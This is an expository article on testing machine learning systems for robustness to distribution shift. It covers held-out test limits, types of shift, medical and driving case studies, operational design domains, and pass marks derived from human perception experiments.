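# Testing AI systems for robustness to differences between training and operating conditions

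## Why a good test score can fail in operation

Robustness testing examines how a machine learning system performs when the data it receives differ from the data used to build it. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters. A training program tunes the parameters until the function's outputs agree with known answers on a large collection of examples, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them, or hospital records that note which patients fell ill. The developers then run the model on further examples, usually from the same collection, and report how often it is right. That score can be a poor guide to performance in the clinic, road or warehouse where the model is used, because the cameras, people, weather and habits there can differ from those behind the original examples.

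The *training distribution* is the mix of cases from which the training data came, including how often each kind of case occurs. The *operating conditions* are the places, people, equipment, weather and practices present when the system is in use. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the data the system receives in operation. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up as the data move away from the training distribution.

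### What a held-out test measures

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written for the US Department of Defense, sets out the standard procedure for evaluating a model. Developers fit the model's parameters on training data. Measuring error on those same data makes the model look better than it is, since a model that merely memorised its examples would make no errors on them. Developers therefore keep back part of the training data, typically 10–20%, as validation data, and choose among candidate models by their error on it. In cross-validation, they repeat the split several times and average the results. The final estimate comes from a *held-out test set*, which comes from the same source as the training data but plays no part in fitting or choosing the model.

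Write *x* for an input, *y* for the correct answer, *f* for the model and ℓ for a loss, that is, a number for how wrong an output is. With P as the training distribution, the expected loss of the model is

R(f; P) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over cases (x, y) drawn from P.

A held-out test estimates this quantity, and the estimate improves as the test set grows. An operator, the person or organisation that uses the system in its real setting, instead bears the loss R(f; Q), which is the same average taken over the distribution Q of cases that occur in operation. The two quantities are equal if Q equals P, but the held-out test does not check whether it does.

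D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the held-out test as a kind of contract that covers only the model's aggregate performance on future data from P, the distribution the test data came from. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, make the same criticism in the context of car engineering. They write that, in practice, developers split whatever data they have into a training set and a test set. The two sets therefore resemble each other, but developers either don't know how they relate to the operational data or assume without checking that all three are alike.

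### One model, two scores

Take a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images and is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images. Its overall score is the average of these two rates, weighted by how common each kind of image is. On a test set with 90% day images the score is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 85.5% + 6% = 91.5%.

An operator whose cameras run around the clock, with as many night images as day images, gets

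0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 47.5% + 30% = 77.5%.

The model and its accuracy by day and by night are unchanged. The 14-point loss is the change in the day share (0.4) multiplied by the gap between the two accuracy rates (35 points).

A bigger test set would not have helped. At the 95% confidence level, the random error on a score of 91.5% is about half a percentage point either way with 10,000 test images, and about a twentieth of a point with a million. Both intervals are far from 77.5%. Brown and colleagues make the general point that more samples reduce the scatter of the estimate, but only a more representative mix of samples removes its bias.

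A statement of the mix of conditions would have helped. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that a test specification should give the share of each condition. Their example has 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. That makes 60% day and 40% night, so the detector above would score 81% if rain made no difference. An operator who knows the separate rates for day and night can calculate the score for any mix of the two. This calculation assumes that night at the new site is as dark as night in the test set, which someone has to check.

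Another weakness of averages is that an ordinary test score gives every case and every error the same weight, as Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. Common cases therefore affect the score most and rare ones least, however serious the rare ones are. For example, each failure of a stop-sign detector lowers its score by the same amount, whether a cyclist is nearby or the road is empty.

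### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The probability of meeting a case (x, y) factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. Statisticians sort distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y | x) = Q(y | x). For example, an app that names garden birds might be trained on summer photographs and used in November, when the pictures are darker and the branches are bare. The correct name for each bird hasn't changed, but the shift still does harm because training fits the rule closely only where there were examples, and few of them resembled the November pictures. The day and night detector is also a case of covariate shift.

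In *label shift*, the frequency of the answers changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same (P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x | y) = Q(x | y)). For example, an app that detects influenza from symptoms might flag 90% of users who have it and 10% of users who do not. In January, with 20% of users infected, 180 of every 260 flags are correct, or 69%. In July, with 2% infected, only 18 of every 116 flags are correct, or 16%, even though influenza causes the same symptoms in both months.

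*Concept shift* is a change in the correct answer for the same input, so that P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). For example, a model that estimates the price of a flat from its size and district will underestimate prices after ten years of rising prices, even if the sizes and districts of the flats on the market have not changed. The developers need new price data to correct this, because the prices in the old data are no longer right.

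Real shifts mix the three. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical systems, lists ordinary reasons why a model does worse at a new hospital, including differences in disease prevalence, referral patterns, scanners, laboratory assays and record-keeping. It calls the deterioration "an expected consequence of dataset shift".

### Equal scores, different models

A second difficulty is what D'Amour and colleagues call *underspecification*. A training procedure can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores, and those scores give no basis for choosing among them.

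A small example shows how. Let each case have two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, and suppose that throughout the training data x₁ = x₂ = y. Consider the models

f(x) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

for any number *a*. On the training data, and on any held-out test set from the same source, each of these models gives exactly the right answer, so all of them have zero error. Now let a case turn up in operation with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The model with a = 1 outputs 1, the model with a = 0 outputs 0, and the rest fall elsewhere. If x₁ is the feature that really matters, only a = 1 is safe. The data contained nothing that could single it out, so the value of *a* depends on incidental choices in the training procedure, such as the random numbers with which training begins.

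D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in practice by repeatedly training models with the same data and procedure, varying only such incidental choices. They then ran *stress tests*, which use data altered or selected to show where performance breaks down. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they found models with equivalent held-out scores that behaved differently in these tests.

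The spread between retrained models distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which a model learns a misleading pattern that is present in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks, which surgeons had drawn around lesions they already judged suspicious. The marks carried real information in the training data, so any model with the best possible held-out score had to use them, and retraining with new random numbers would have produced the same dependence. Developers need different data to fix that fault. With underspecification, a well-behaved model may exist with an equally good held-out score, and developers need another test to find it.

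### A breast-screening system in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) caught a shift in live hospital use, which they report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Google's mammography system gives each case a score and recommends recalling the woman for further examination if the score exceeds a threshold. On 115,973 past screenings from 2015–2016 at five British services, the system detected more cancers than the first human reader, with a recall rate of 6.5% compared with the reader's 5.5%.

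In 2023 the team ran the system at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services, using an initial threshold set on data from 2016. The deployment was silent, so its outputs did not affect anyone's care. After about two weeks the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service, where human first readers recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where they recalled 5.3%. The team then raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while first readers recalled 4.7% at both services.

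The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC), a common measure of such systems, hardly showed the problem. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. The system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts, but the scores had moved relative to the fixed threshold. Cancers made up less than 1% of the London cases, so a change in their frequency cannot explain the excess, which must have come almost entirely from women in whom screening found no cancer.

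In the older data, the recall rate was already higher on images from one newer scanner model, at 10.9%, than on images from its predecessor, at 6.3%. But only 4,692 cases, about 4% of the total, came from that newer model, so they had little effect on the average, just as the night images had little effect on the detector's 91.5%. Kelly and colleagues attribute the London result to a general shift between 2016 and 2023, and how much of it was due to scanners is unknown.

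An older model did worse because its ranking itself was weak. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. An external validation published in 2021 found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan. At the threshold used there, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled this result with two later studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

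Shift is probably only part of the explanation. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) also blame Epic's comparison with non-clinical outcome labels and the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor, since a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection. They tested the second version, which each site had fine-tuned on its own records, and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. Yet the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many more patients than expected, or raised many more alerts.

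It is hard to establish how common such losses are, because few medical systems are tested on outside data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review of deep learning studies that included such a test. Most of the models performed worse on the outside data, and in almost a quarter of the studies the drop exceeded 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

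### Robustness, generalisation and attack

Engineers use *generalisation* to mean good performance on new cases from the training distribution, which a held-out test measures. Robustness concerns performance on cases from outside that distribution. Brown and colleagues note that a more robust model may have a somewhat higher error on the original test set, so a buyer who compares only held-out scores may pick the less robust product. They call for graceful degradation, in which error grows gradually as the data become less familiar.

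Unfamiliar data can have natural or deliberate causes. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives three examples of natural causes: a lack of training data from below-freezing weather, dirt that slowly builds up on a sensor, and an update to the sensor's software. Deliberate causes include altered stop signs that a classifier mistakes for speed-limit signs. An attacker searches for an input on which a particular model fails, whereas fog and dirt occur regardless of which model is in use. It makes sense to ask how often each natural condition occurs and what the error is under it, but the frequency of attacks depends on the attacker. Brown and colleagues recommend computing worst-case changes even where nobody expects an attack, because they may expose weaknesses that random changes miss.

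Natural variation can have serious consequences. The US road safety regulator NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The agency says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. The investigation is still open and has not found a defect. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the nine reports without knowing how many miles were driven in such conditions.

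### Developer, evaluator and operator

Brown and colleagues divide the work among three parties. The developer designs and trains the model. The evaluator, who should be independent of the developer, tests it on data the developer has not seen. The operator uses the model and monitors its performance. If it performs poorly, it goes back for redesign and a new evaluation.

Testing is kept separate from development because a developer, though it wants the model to work in the field, has a strong motive to meet whatever criteria the evaluator sets. A narrow test therefore encourages the developer to build a model suited only to a narrow range of conditions. Test data also no longer count as unseen once a developer has had them. The evaluator can require the developer to deliver the model and then test it privately, or can send the developer inputs without answers and score the outputs. The evaluator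 should also tell the operator plainly the conditions under which it tested the model.

Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, and that more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025.

Testing for shift, and building systems that withstand it, takes four steps. The developer and evaluator *elicit* from operators the conditions the system must handle and record them as an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. They *anticipate* how the data will vary within those conditions and over time. The evaluator then *tests* the model on perturbations, which are controlled changes to single inputs or to the mix of cases, each at a stated strength, or *severity*. Finally, the developer *trains* the model to withstand such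 changes. The evaluator keeps some test data back, because data used in training can no longer serve as an independent check.

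## Finding out from operators what conditions the system must handle

Operators know things about a site that a training set does not contain, such as how thick the fog gets and what the night shift does when an alarm keeps sounding. Engineers call collecting this knowledge *requirements elicitation*. A requirement states what a system must do, or the conditions in which it must do it. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) lists three sources of requirements: people with a stake in the system, existing documents, and systems already in operation. Analysts typically return to these sources several times, adding detail each time.

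Suppose a haulage company wants a camera system for its yard tractors, the vehicles that move trailers around a depot. The system must brake when a person is in the way. The yard manager tells the developer, "It must work in fog at dawn." The developer cannot test this requirement yet, because the manager has not said how thick the fog is, how dark it is or how many missed people would be too many.

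### Whom to ask and what to ask

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) sets out a procedure for organisations that adopt AI. The procedure involves the people who decide whether to deploy the system, those who will use it or answer for its results, and those who stand to gain or lose by how evaluators judge it. At the depot these include the yard manager, the tractor drivers, the mechanics who look after the cameras, and visiting lorry drivers. The lorry drivers are easy to forget because they never touch the system, but they are among the people it may fail to detect.

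The questions should produce facts that a tester can use:

- *Conditions.* When was the last foggy morning, and what was the farthest thing you could see?
- *Equipment.* Which cameras do the tractors carry, who cleans them, and what happens when one breaks?
- *Workarounds.* What do you do when the official procedure takes too long?
- *Rare events.* What has gone wrong here, or nearly gone wrong, in the past five years?
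- *Cost of each error.* What happens if the system misses a person? What happens if it brakes for nothing?

Asking about a particular morning is more useful than asking "Is fog a problem?", which invites an opinion. The two consequences in the last question are linked. One false stop wastes a few seconds, but a driver who gets ten in a shift may switch the system off, which removes its protection entirely.

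Holmes and colleagues suggest that a language model can pull constraints and unusual cases out of policies and logs before the interviews start. They add that finding out about informal workarounds, time pressure and incentives typically requires direct contact with the people concerned. They illustrate the procedure with a rail company that wants to screen job applicants, but they do not test whether it leads to better evaluations.

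### What each technique reveals and misses

Interviews are good for learning about past events, people's reasons and the consequences of errors. They miss whatever people do out of habit, have forgotten or would rather not admit. People can also be wrong about the equipment they already have. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (Karper, Tamburri and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirements process at an energy company that was replacing its emissions-reporting software, a conventional system without AI. The staff generally judged the resulting requirements understandable and correct, but they disagreed substantially about which ones the old software already met. An analyst should therefore check statements about present conditions against logs or the equipment itself.

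Watching operators work reveals habits they would not think to mention in an interview. An analyst at the depot would arrive before dawn, break the job into subtasks such as reversing up to a trailer and coupling it, and note what the driver sees and does in each. She might find that drivers wipe the lens with a sleeve, or that they turn on headlamps in fog, which throws glare back into the camera. Observation does not reveal the reasons for the behaviour or anything that does not happen that day, and some people follow the rules more closely when someone is watching.

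A scenario is a short description of one concrete situation, including the time, place, people and objects involved. Experts find it easier to correct a scenario than to list conditions from scratch. Scenarios also reveal combinations of conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, but they miss situations that none of the experts has imagined.

Workshops bring several groups together, which exposes conflicts between them. For example, the safety officer may accept twenty false stops a day where the drivers would accept two. But junior staff may keep quiet in front of their managers. Karper and colleagues used the Delphi method to build agreement. Participants in a Delphi study usually answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

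A prototype is an early version of the system that people can try. It prompts reactions they could not have put into words beforehand, but only to the inputs the developer gives it.

### What developers do in practice

*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who build machine learning systems. The survey received 276 responses between January and April 2022, of which the 188 complete ones, from 25 countries, were analysed. Interviews were the most common technique for gathering requirements (56%), followed by prototypes (44%), scenarios and workshops (43% each) and observation (37%). Respondents could choose more than one technique. About 17% reported that nobody documented the requirements.

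These figures are less precise than they look. Kalinowski and colleagues report a confidence interval of 55.6% to 56.0% for interviews. That width matches the scatter of an average over the 1,000 resamples they drew from their own data, and they could narrow it by drawing more resamples without surveying anyone else. The usual formula for a random sample of 188 people gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The respondents weren't a random sample either, since the team sent the survey to partner companies and posted it on social media. So the order of prototypes, scenarios and workshops is meaningless, though the 19-point gap between interviews and observation is probably real for people like these respondents.

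*Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (Alves, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 72 Brazilian respondents separately. Interviews were again the most common technique, at 69%, and observation was the least common of those listed, at 36%. These 72 people are among the 188 respondents, so their answers do not independently confirm the results from the full group.

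The survey covers developers' habits, not how well the techniques work, and operators did not take part. It suggests that requirements specialists seldom do the asking, since only 11% of respondents named requirements engineers as the people who handle requirements, while 56% named project leaders and 55% named data scientists. Asked for the hardest tasks, 67% chose managing customers' expectations and 57% chose aligning requirements with data. The depot would face the second problem if its developer had no pictures taken in fog.

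### Requirements that nobody wrote down

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) examines how many requirements went unrecorded in one project. The project team built a classifier to sort citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform, which holds more than 60,000 of them. The researchers collected 43 artefacts from 15 months of work: task descriptions, code changes, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes. From these they reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria. The team had stated only 38 of them (40%) explicitly in a task description or meeting note, and those 38 included none of the 17 criteria for the project's success. Interviews with six participants then revealed 21 more requirements and criteria.

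The team discovered many requirements only when it tried to run something. It had developed the classifier on graphics processors, and then learned that the production computers had none. The product software was designed to receive three categories with a score for each, but it received one category with three scores. One participant had expected the classifier to have "a high hit rate", but admitted that the team never defined how high.

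The 40% comes from a single project, and another analyst might have divided the requirements differently. The first author, an engineer on the team, conducted the interviews and most of the analysis. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have softened their criticism because they worked with him. A developer who interviews its own customers runs the same risk, so the independent evaluator should conduct some of the interviews. To capture unwritten requirements with little effort, the researchers propose adding a field to every experiment report for any requirement that the experiment revealed.

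### The operational design domain

Developers record operators' answers about conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from automated driving, where the standard definition, reproduced in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), lists weather, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, with entries for the field of application and the roles of the people involved.

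*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) divides an ODD into two parts. The *taxonomy* lists the parameters, such as a car's speed, and the range of each. The *ontology* describes how the parameters depend on one another. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed.

Developers need the relations between parameters as well as the ranges, because ranges alone allow combinations that never occur. If the depot's ODD allows temperatures from −10 to 35°C and also allows snow, it allows snow at 35°C. Testing that combination would waste effort. The relations are also harder to elicit than the ranges. Christensen and colleagues observe that some ranges are fairly obvious, but that the connections between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex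 as the weather. They derive the ODD from recorded data instead.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as rain and brightness, describe conditions outside the product. Operational parameters, such as altitude, describe the product itself. System health parameters specify whether the product must keep working with a worn part or a failed sensor. Operators may leave out this last group if the interviewer asks only about weather. Where the mix of conditions matters, as it did for the day and night detector, the ODD should also record how often each value occurs.

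### An ODD for detecting drones

In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) built an ODD for a ground-based system that uses radar and a camera to detect drones entering a protected area. They began with scenarios from experts. In one, it is 2 pm on a clear winter day in Europe, and the sun is in the camera's picture. The system stands in a town with buildings less than 15 m high behind it. A drone 50 cm across enters from the left, 450 m away, and flies straight towards the system at 1 m/s.

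The team used the scenarios to set limits on the conditions the system must handle. Intruders have two or four rotors and measure 0.5 to 1 m. The surroundings are urban, suburban or rural, the time is between 6 am and 10 pm, and the lighting ranges from sunny to slightly cloudy.

The detection model receives only pixels, so the team next restated these limits as properties of the image, including the drone's size in pixels, its position in the frame and the average brightness. This revealed that 70% of the drones in the original images sat in a narrow area at the centre. The ODD required them to appear evenly across the frame, because a real intruder comes in from the side, so the team made additional images with the drones elsewhere.

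Belcaid and colleagues also listed hard cases that the data must include, such as a green drone in front of grass. They treated distant aeroplanes, which look like drones, as outliers. Forbidding installation near airports can make these aeroplanes as rare as necessary, but only if the operator obeys the rule. To pass, the system had to reach 90% correct classification in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest. It also had to miss fewer than 20% of drones and keep its false alarm rate below 20%.

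Testers could still disagree about how to apply the published limits, such as what counts as "slightly cloudy". The limits also don't specify how light depends on hour and season, so 10 pm in winter is within the time limit even though it can't be sunny. Belcaid and colleagues give one size limit as 100 px², but check it against boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, which are a hundred times as large in area. They leave a more precise and complete ODD to future work, and they do not report how the system performed at a real site.

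### From "fog at dawn" to a requirement

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a specification for an AI system as a set of evaluation data, one or more quality measures, and a threshold for each. The yard manager's remark contains none of these. The following steps supply them, using invented figures.

Testers choose a measurable quantity for each condition that operators describe. Fog is usually measured by visibility in metres, which a sensor in the yard can record, and dawn by light level in lux, using a light meter.

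Drivers say that on bad mornings they can see the fuel tank 60 m away but not the gate at 150 m, and that they stop work when they can no longer see the tank. The developer sets the lower limit for visibility at 50 m, which leaves a small margin, and the upper limit at 1,000 m, because meteorologists define fog as visibility below that distance. The range for light is 1 to 400 lux, based on readings from several mornings.

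**Record the relations.** Observation has shown that in fog the ground is wet and the headlamps are on. Tests in fog need both.

The developer works out how far ahead the system must detect obstacles from the distance a tractor needs to stop. The tractors are limited to 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. If the system and brakes take 1.5 seconds to respond, the tractor travels 5.56 × 1.5 = 8.3 m before it begins to slow. If it then slows at 2.5 m/s² on wet ground, it needs another 5.56² / (2 × 2.5) = 6.2 m. The total is 14.5 m, and the developer asks for detection at 20 m to leave a margin.

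**Set the minimum performance.** The manager would like the system never to miss anyone, but no finite number of trials could confirm that. In the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the record of a workshop for the US Air Force, the tester Dave Coppler recalls that his former unit judged "good enough" by comparison with what it already had. At the depot that would be an attentive driver, whose performance the developer can measure in an experiment. Suppose the company settles on 98%, with at most one false stop in a shift. The requirement then reads:

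> At a visibility of 50 to 1,000 m and a light level of 1 to 400 lux, on wet ground and with headlamps on, the system shall detect at least 98% of people in the tractor's path while they are at least 20 m away. It shall brake without cause no more than once in eight hours of driving.

To decide how many trials are enough, the company needs a limit on the probability that a test accepts a system that fails its specification, as Alenezi recommends. If the limit is 5% and no misses are allowed, the company needs 149 trials. A system that detects exactly 98% of people has a 0.98ⁿ probability of completing *n* trials without a miss, and this first falls below 5% at *n* = 149. A worse system is even less likely to pass. If the company wants to allow one miss, it needs 236 trials.

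Each trial must be a separate approach to a person. Belcaid and colleagues make the same point about drones, where many pictures of one intrusion still count as one intrusion. The fog must also vary, since 149 successes at a visibility of 800 m would be little evidence of how the system performs at 60 m. Testing three bands of visibility, with 149 approaches in each, would require 447 approaches. If the depot has twelve foggy dawns a year, testers would have to stage about 37 approaches on each to finish within a year. That is a strong reason to supplement real fog with artificially altered images.

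The requirement also needs a rule for what the system does when visibility is below 50 m, which is outside its ODD. The system could warn the driver and stop the tractor, but it would first have to detect that its view is poor. That ability is at issue in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla.

### Conditions that operators have not met

Operators can describe only what they have experienced, so the ODD may still be incomplete. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off system whose ODD has an upper speed limit of Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off. If the designers had meant to include these aircraft, they would discover the gap only in operation and would have to raise the limit, for example to Mach 0.5. An ODD can also lack a whole parameter. A yard tractor with condensation inside its lens would satisfy every limit in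 the fog requirement, because nobody listed the state of the lens.

Prototypes are a partial answer, because people can often reject a design even when they could not have specified what they wanted. In the Brazilian project, several people had worked on the category list and it seemed nearly finished when someone rejected it, saying "that's not at all what I want". The director of the government body that had requested the platform looked at a table with one label per proposal and asked whether a proposal could have only one, explaining that almost every proposal involves several policies. However, when experts examined a sample and called the classification "still very far off", the team learned that it had a problem but not how good the classification had to be. Reactions are also limited to the conditions a prototype shows, so a driver who watches the depot's prototype on sunny footage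 will not mention fog.

Field observation can turn up conditions that nobody thought of, but only if they occur while someone is there. With twelve foggy dawns a year, an analyst who visits on ten random mornings has a (1 − 12/365)¹⁰ ≈ 72% chance of seeing none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would need 90 mornings. Visiting in the foggy season would be far quicker, but she would have to know about the fog already. For conditions that nobody knows about, automatic recording is cheaper than an analyst's time. The depot could run the system for a year while it is disconnected from the brakes, and log every time it would have applied them. The silent run at the London breast-screening sites was a test of this kind.

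*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* says that nobody can list every driving situation and recommends that tests cover all the essential scenarios instead. Belcaid and colleagues likewise treat the definition of an ODD as iterative. When a new condition turns up, the developer adds a parameter or widens a range, and the evaluator tests the system under that condition before the operator relies on it.

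## Turning human performance into pass marks

The fog limit for the yard tractors came from what drivers said they could see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measure such limits by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their rule is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the system's either. They argue that machine vision takes over tasks that people normally do, such as watching the road, so it should cope with at least the changes that people can.

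To apply the rule, a tester needs a scale for how much an image has changed and must know the point on that scale where people begin to make more mistakes. The *human-tolerated range* is everything below that point.

### A scale for visual change

Hu and colleagues measure the altered image itself, rather than relying on the setting of the software that alters it, because the same setting affects images differently. Adding the same amount of brightness, for example, can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph and harder to see in a bright one. Their score, called visual information fidelity (VIF), uses statistical models of natural scenes and human vision to estimate how much information a person could extract from the altered image, as a fraction of what they could extract from the original. A score of 1 means that the altered image is as good as the original, and a score above 1 means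 that it is better.

Another score, the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), is infinite when a change is too faint to see. For an original image x and an altered version x′, the visual change Δᵥ is

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1,

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

An altered image with a VIF of 0.16 therefore has a visual change of 0.84. A follow-up by the same group, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), shows a photograph with different amounts of artificial frost. A trace of frost scores 0.005, and two heavier coatings score 0.71 and 0.96.

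Calculating VIF requires the unaltered original image. Testers have this when software adds the frost or fog, but not when the weather does, because they cannot photograph the same scene with and without it at the same moment. VIF also suits only some changes, including noise, blur and altered contrast, but not geometric ones such as rotation.

### Two requirements

Let f be the model, f* the function that gives the correct answers, and P the distribution of original images. Let P(t) be the distribution of images that a given transformation has changed visually by at most t. Let m be a measure of task performance, such as accuracy.

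*Correctness-preservation* requires the model to be at least as accurate on altered images, up to a limit t_c, as on the originals:

m(f, f*; P(t_c)) ≥ m(f, f*; P).

*Prediction-preservation* concerns whether the model gives the same answer before and after the change, whether or not that answer is right. If s is the share of images on which the answer stays the same, the requirement is

s(f; P(t_p)) ≥ s(f; P(ε)),

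where t_p is the limit and ε is a very small visual change. The baseline is barely altered images because the originals, compared with themselves, would always score 100%. Nobody has to label the images to check this requirement, so an operator could check it on pictures from its own site.

Hu and colleagues illustrate correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on three photographs and six brightened versions of them. The model correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six altered images. Its accuracy was one third on both sets, so it satisfied correctness-preservation. It kept its answer on all three of the least altered images but on only five of the full six, so it failed prediction-preservation.

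A model that is wrong two times in three can therefore meet the first requirement, because that requirement compares the model only with itself. The depot would still need its separate minimum of 98% detection.

### What people could still recognise

About 2,000 people took part in the experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The team used a hazard checklist to help select eight transformations. For each one it made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image, which produced 40,000 answers for each type of image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The team also tried four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, a collection of low-resolution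 images.

| Transformation | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
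| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

For frost on ImageNet, a model's accuracy should not fall for visual changes up to 0.84, and its answers should stay as consistent as for barely altered images up to 0.91. (For brightness, the text of the paper gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of the 0.87 in its table.)

To find each limit, Hu and colleagues sorted the image pairs into equal-width intervals of visual change and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to compare people's accuracy in each interval with their accuracy on the originals. The limit is the visual change at which accuracy drops by a statistically significant amount. For prediction-preservation, they compared the share of unchanged answers with the share among the 5% of pairs with the least visual change.

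This method makes the limit depend on the size of the experiment. Suppose people are right on 95% of the originals, and 5,000 answers fall evenly into 40 intervals, 125 in each. Accuracy in an interval must fall to about 91% before the test detects a drop. With ten times as many answers, a fall to 94% would be enough. A smaller experiment therefore tends to set a higher limit, which demands more of the system. The baseline for prediction-preservation comes from only about 50 pairs per transformation, which may be one reason the two contrast limits on ImageNet are so far apart.

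Experiments with people are expensive, so Hu and colleagues checked whether others could reuse the limits. They fitted curves to two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found that both agreed with the curve for the full set. This is a weak test because each subset is part of the full set. The limits do not apply to a different kind of image, as the two frost limits of 0.84 and 0.61 show.

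### How 13 models did

To check a model, the evaluator alters images at random settings, keeps the visual change within the limit and measures the shortfall Δm, which is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the altered images. Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 images and used the spread between batches as the uncertainty σ. A model passes with 95% confidence if

Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0.

For ResNet50 with Gaussian noise (random speckle), the shortfall was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061. The sum is 0.0045 + 0.0100 = 0.0145, so the model failed.

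None of the 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this is partly due to the test. ResNet50 was right on 99.53% of the original images, and if σ had stayed the same, it would have needed 100.53% on the altered images to pass. Larger batches would reduce σ and make a pass possible. The sizes of the shortfalls are more informative. In the published comparison, the ImageNet models lost only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 models lost 0.8 to 8 points. Before any allowance for uncertainty, several ImageNet models kept their answers at least as consistently as required.

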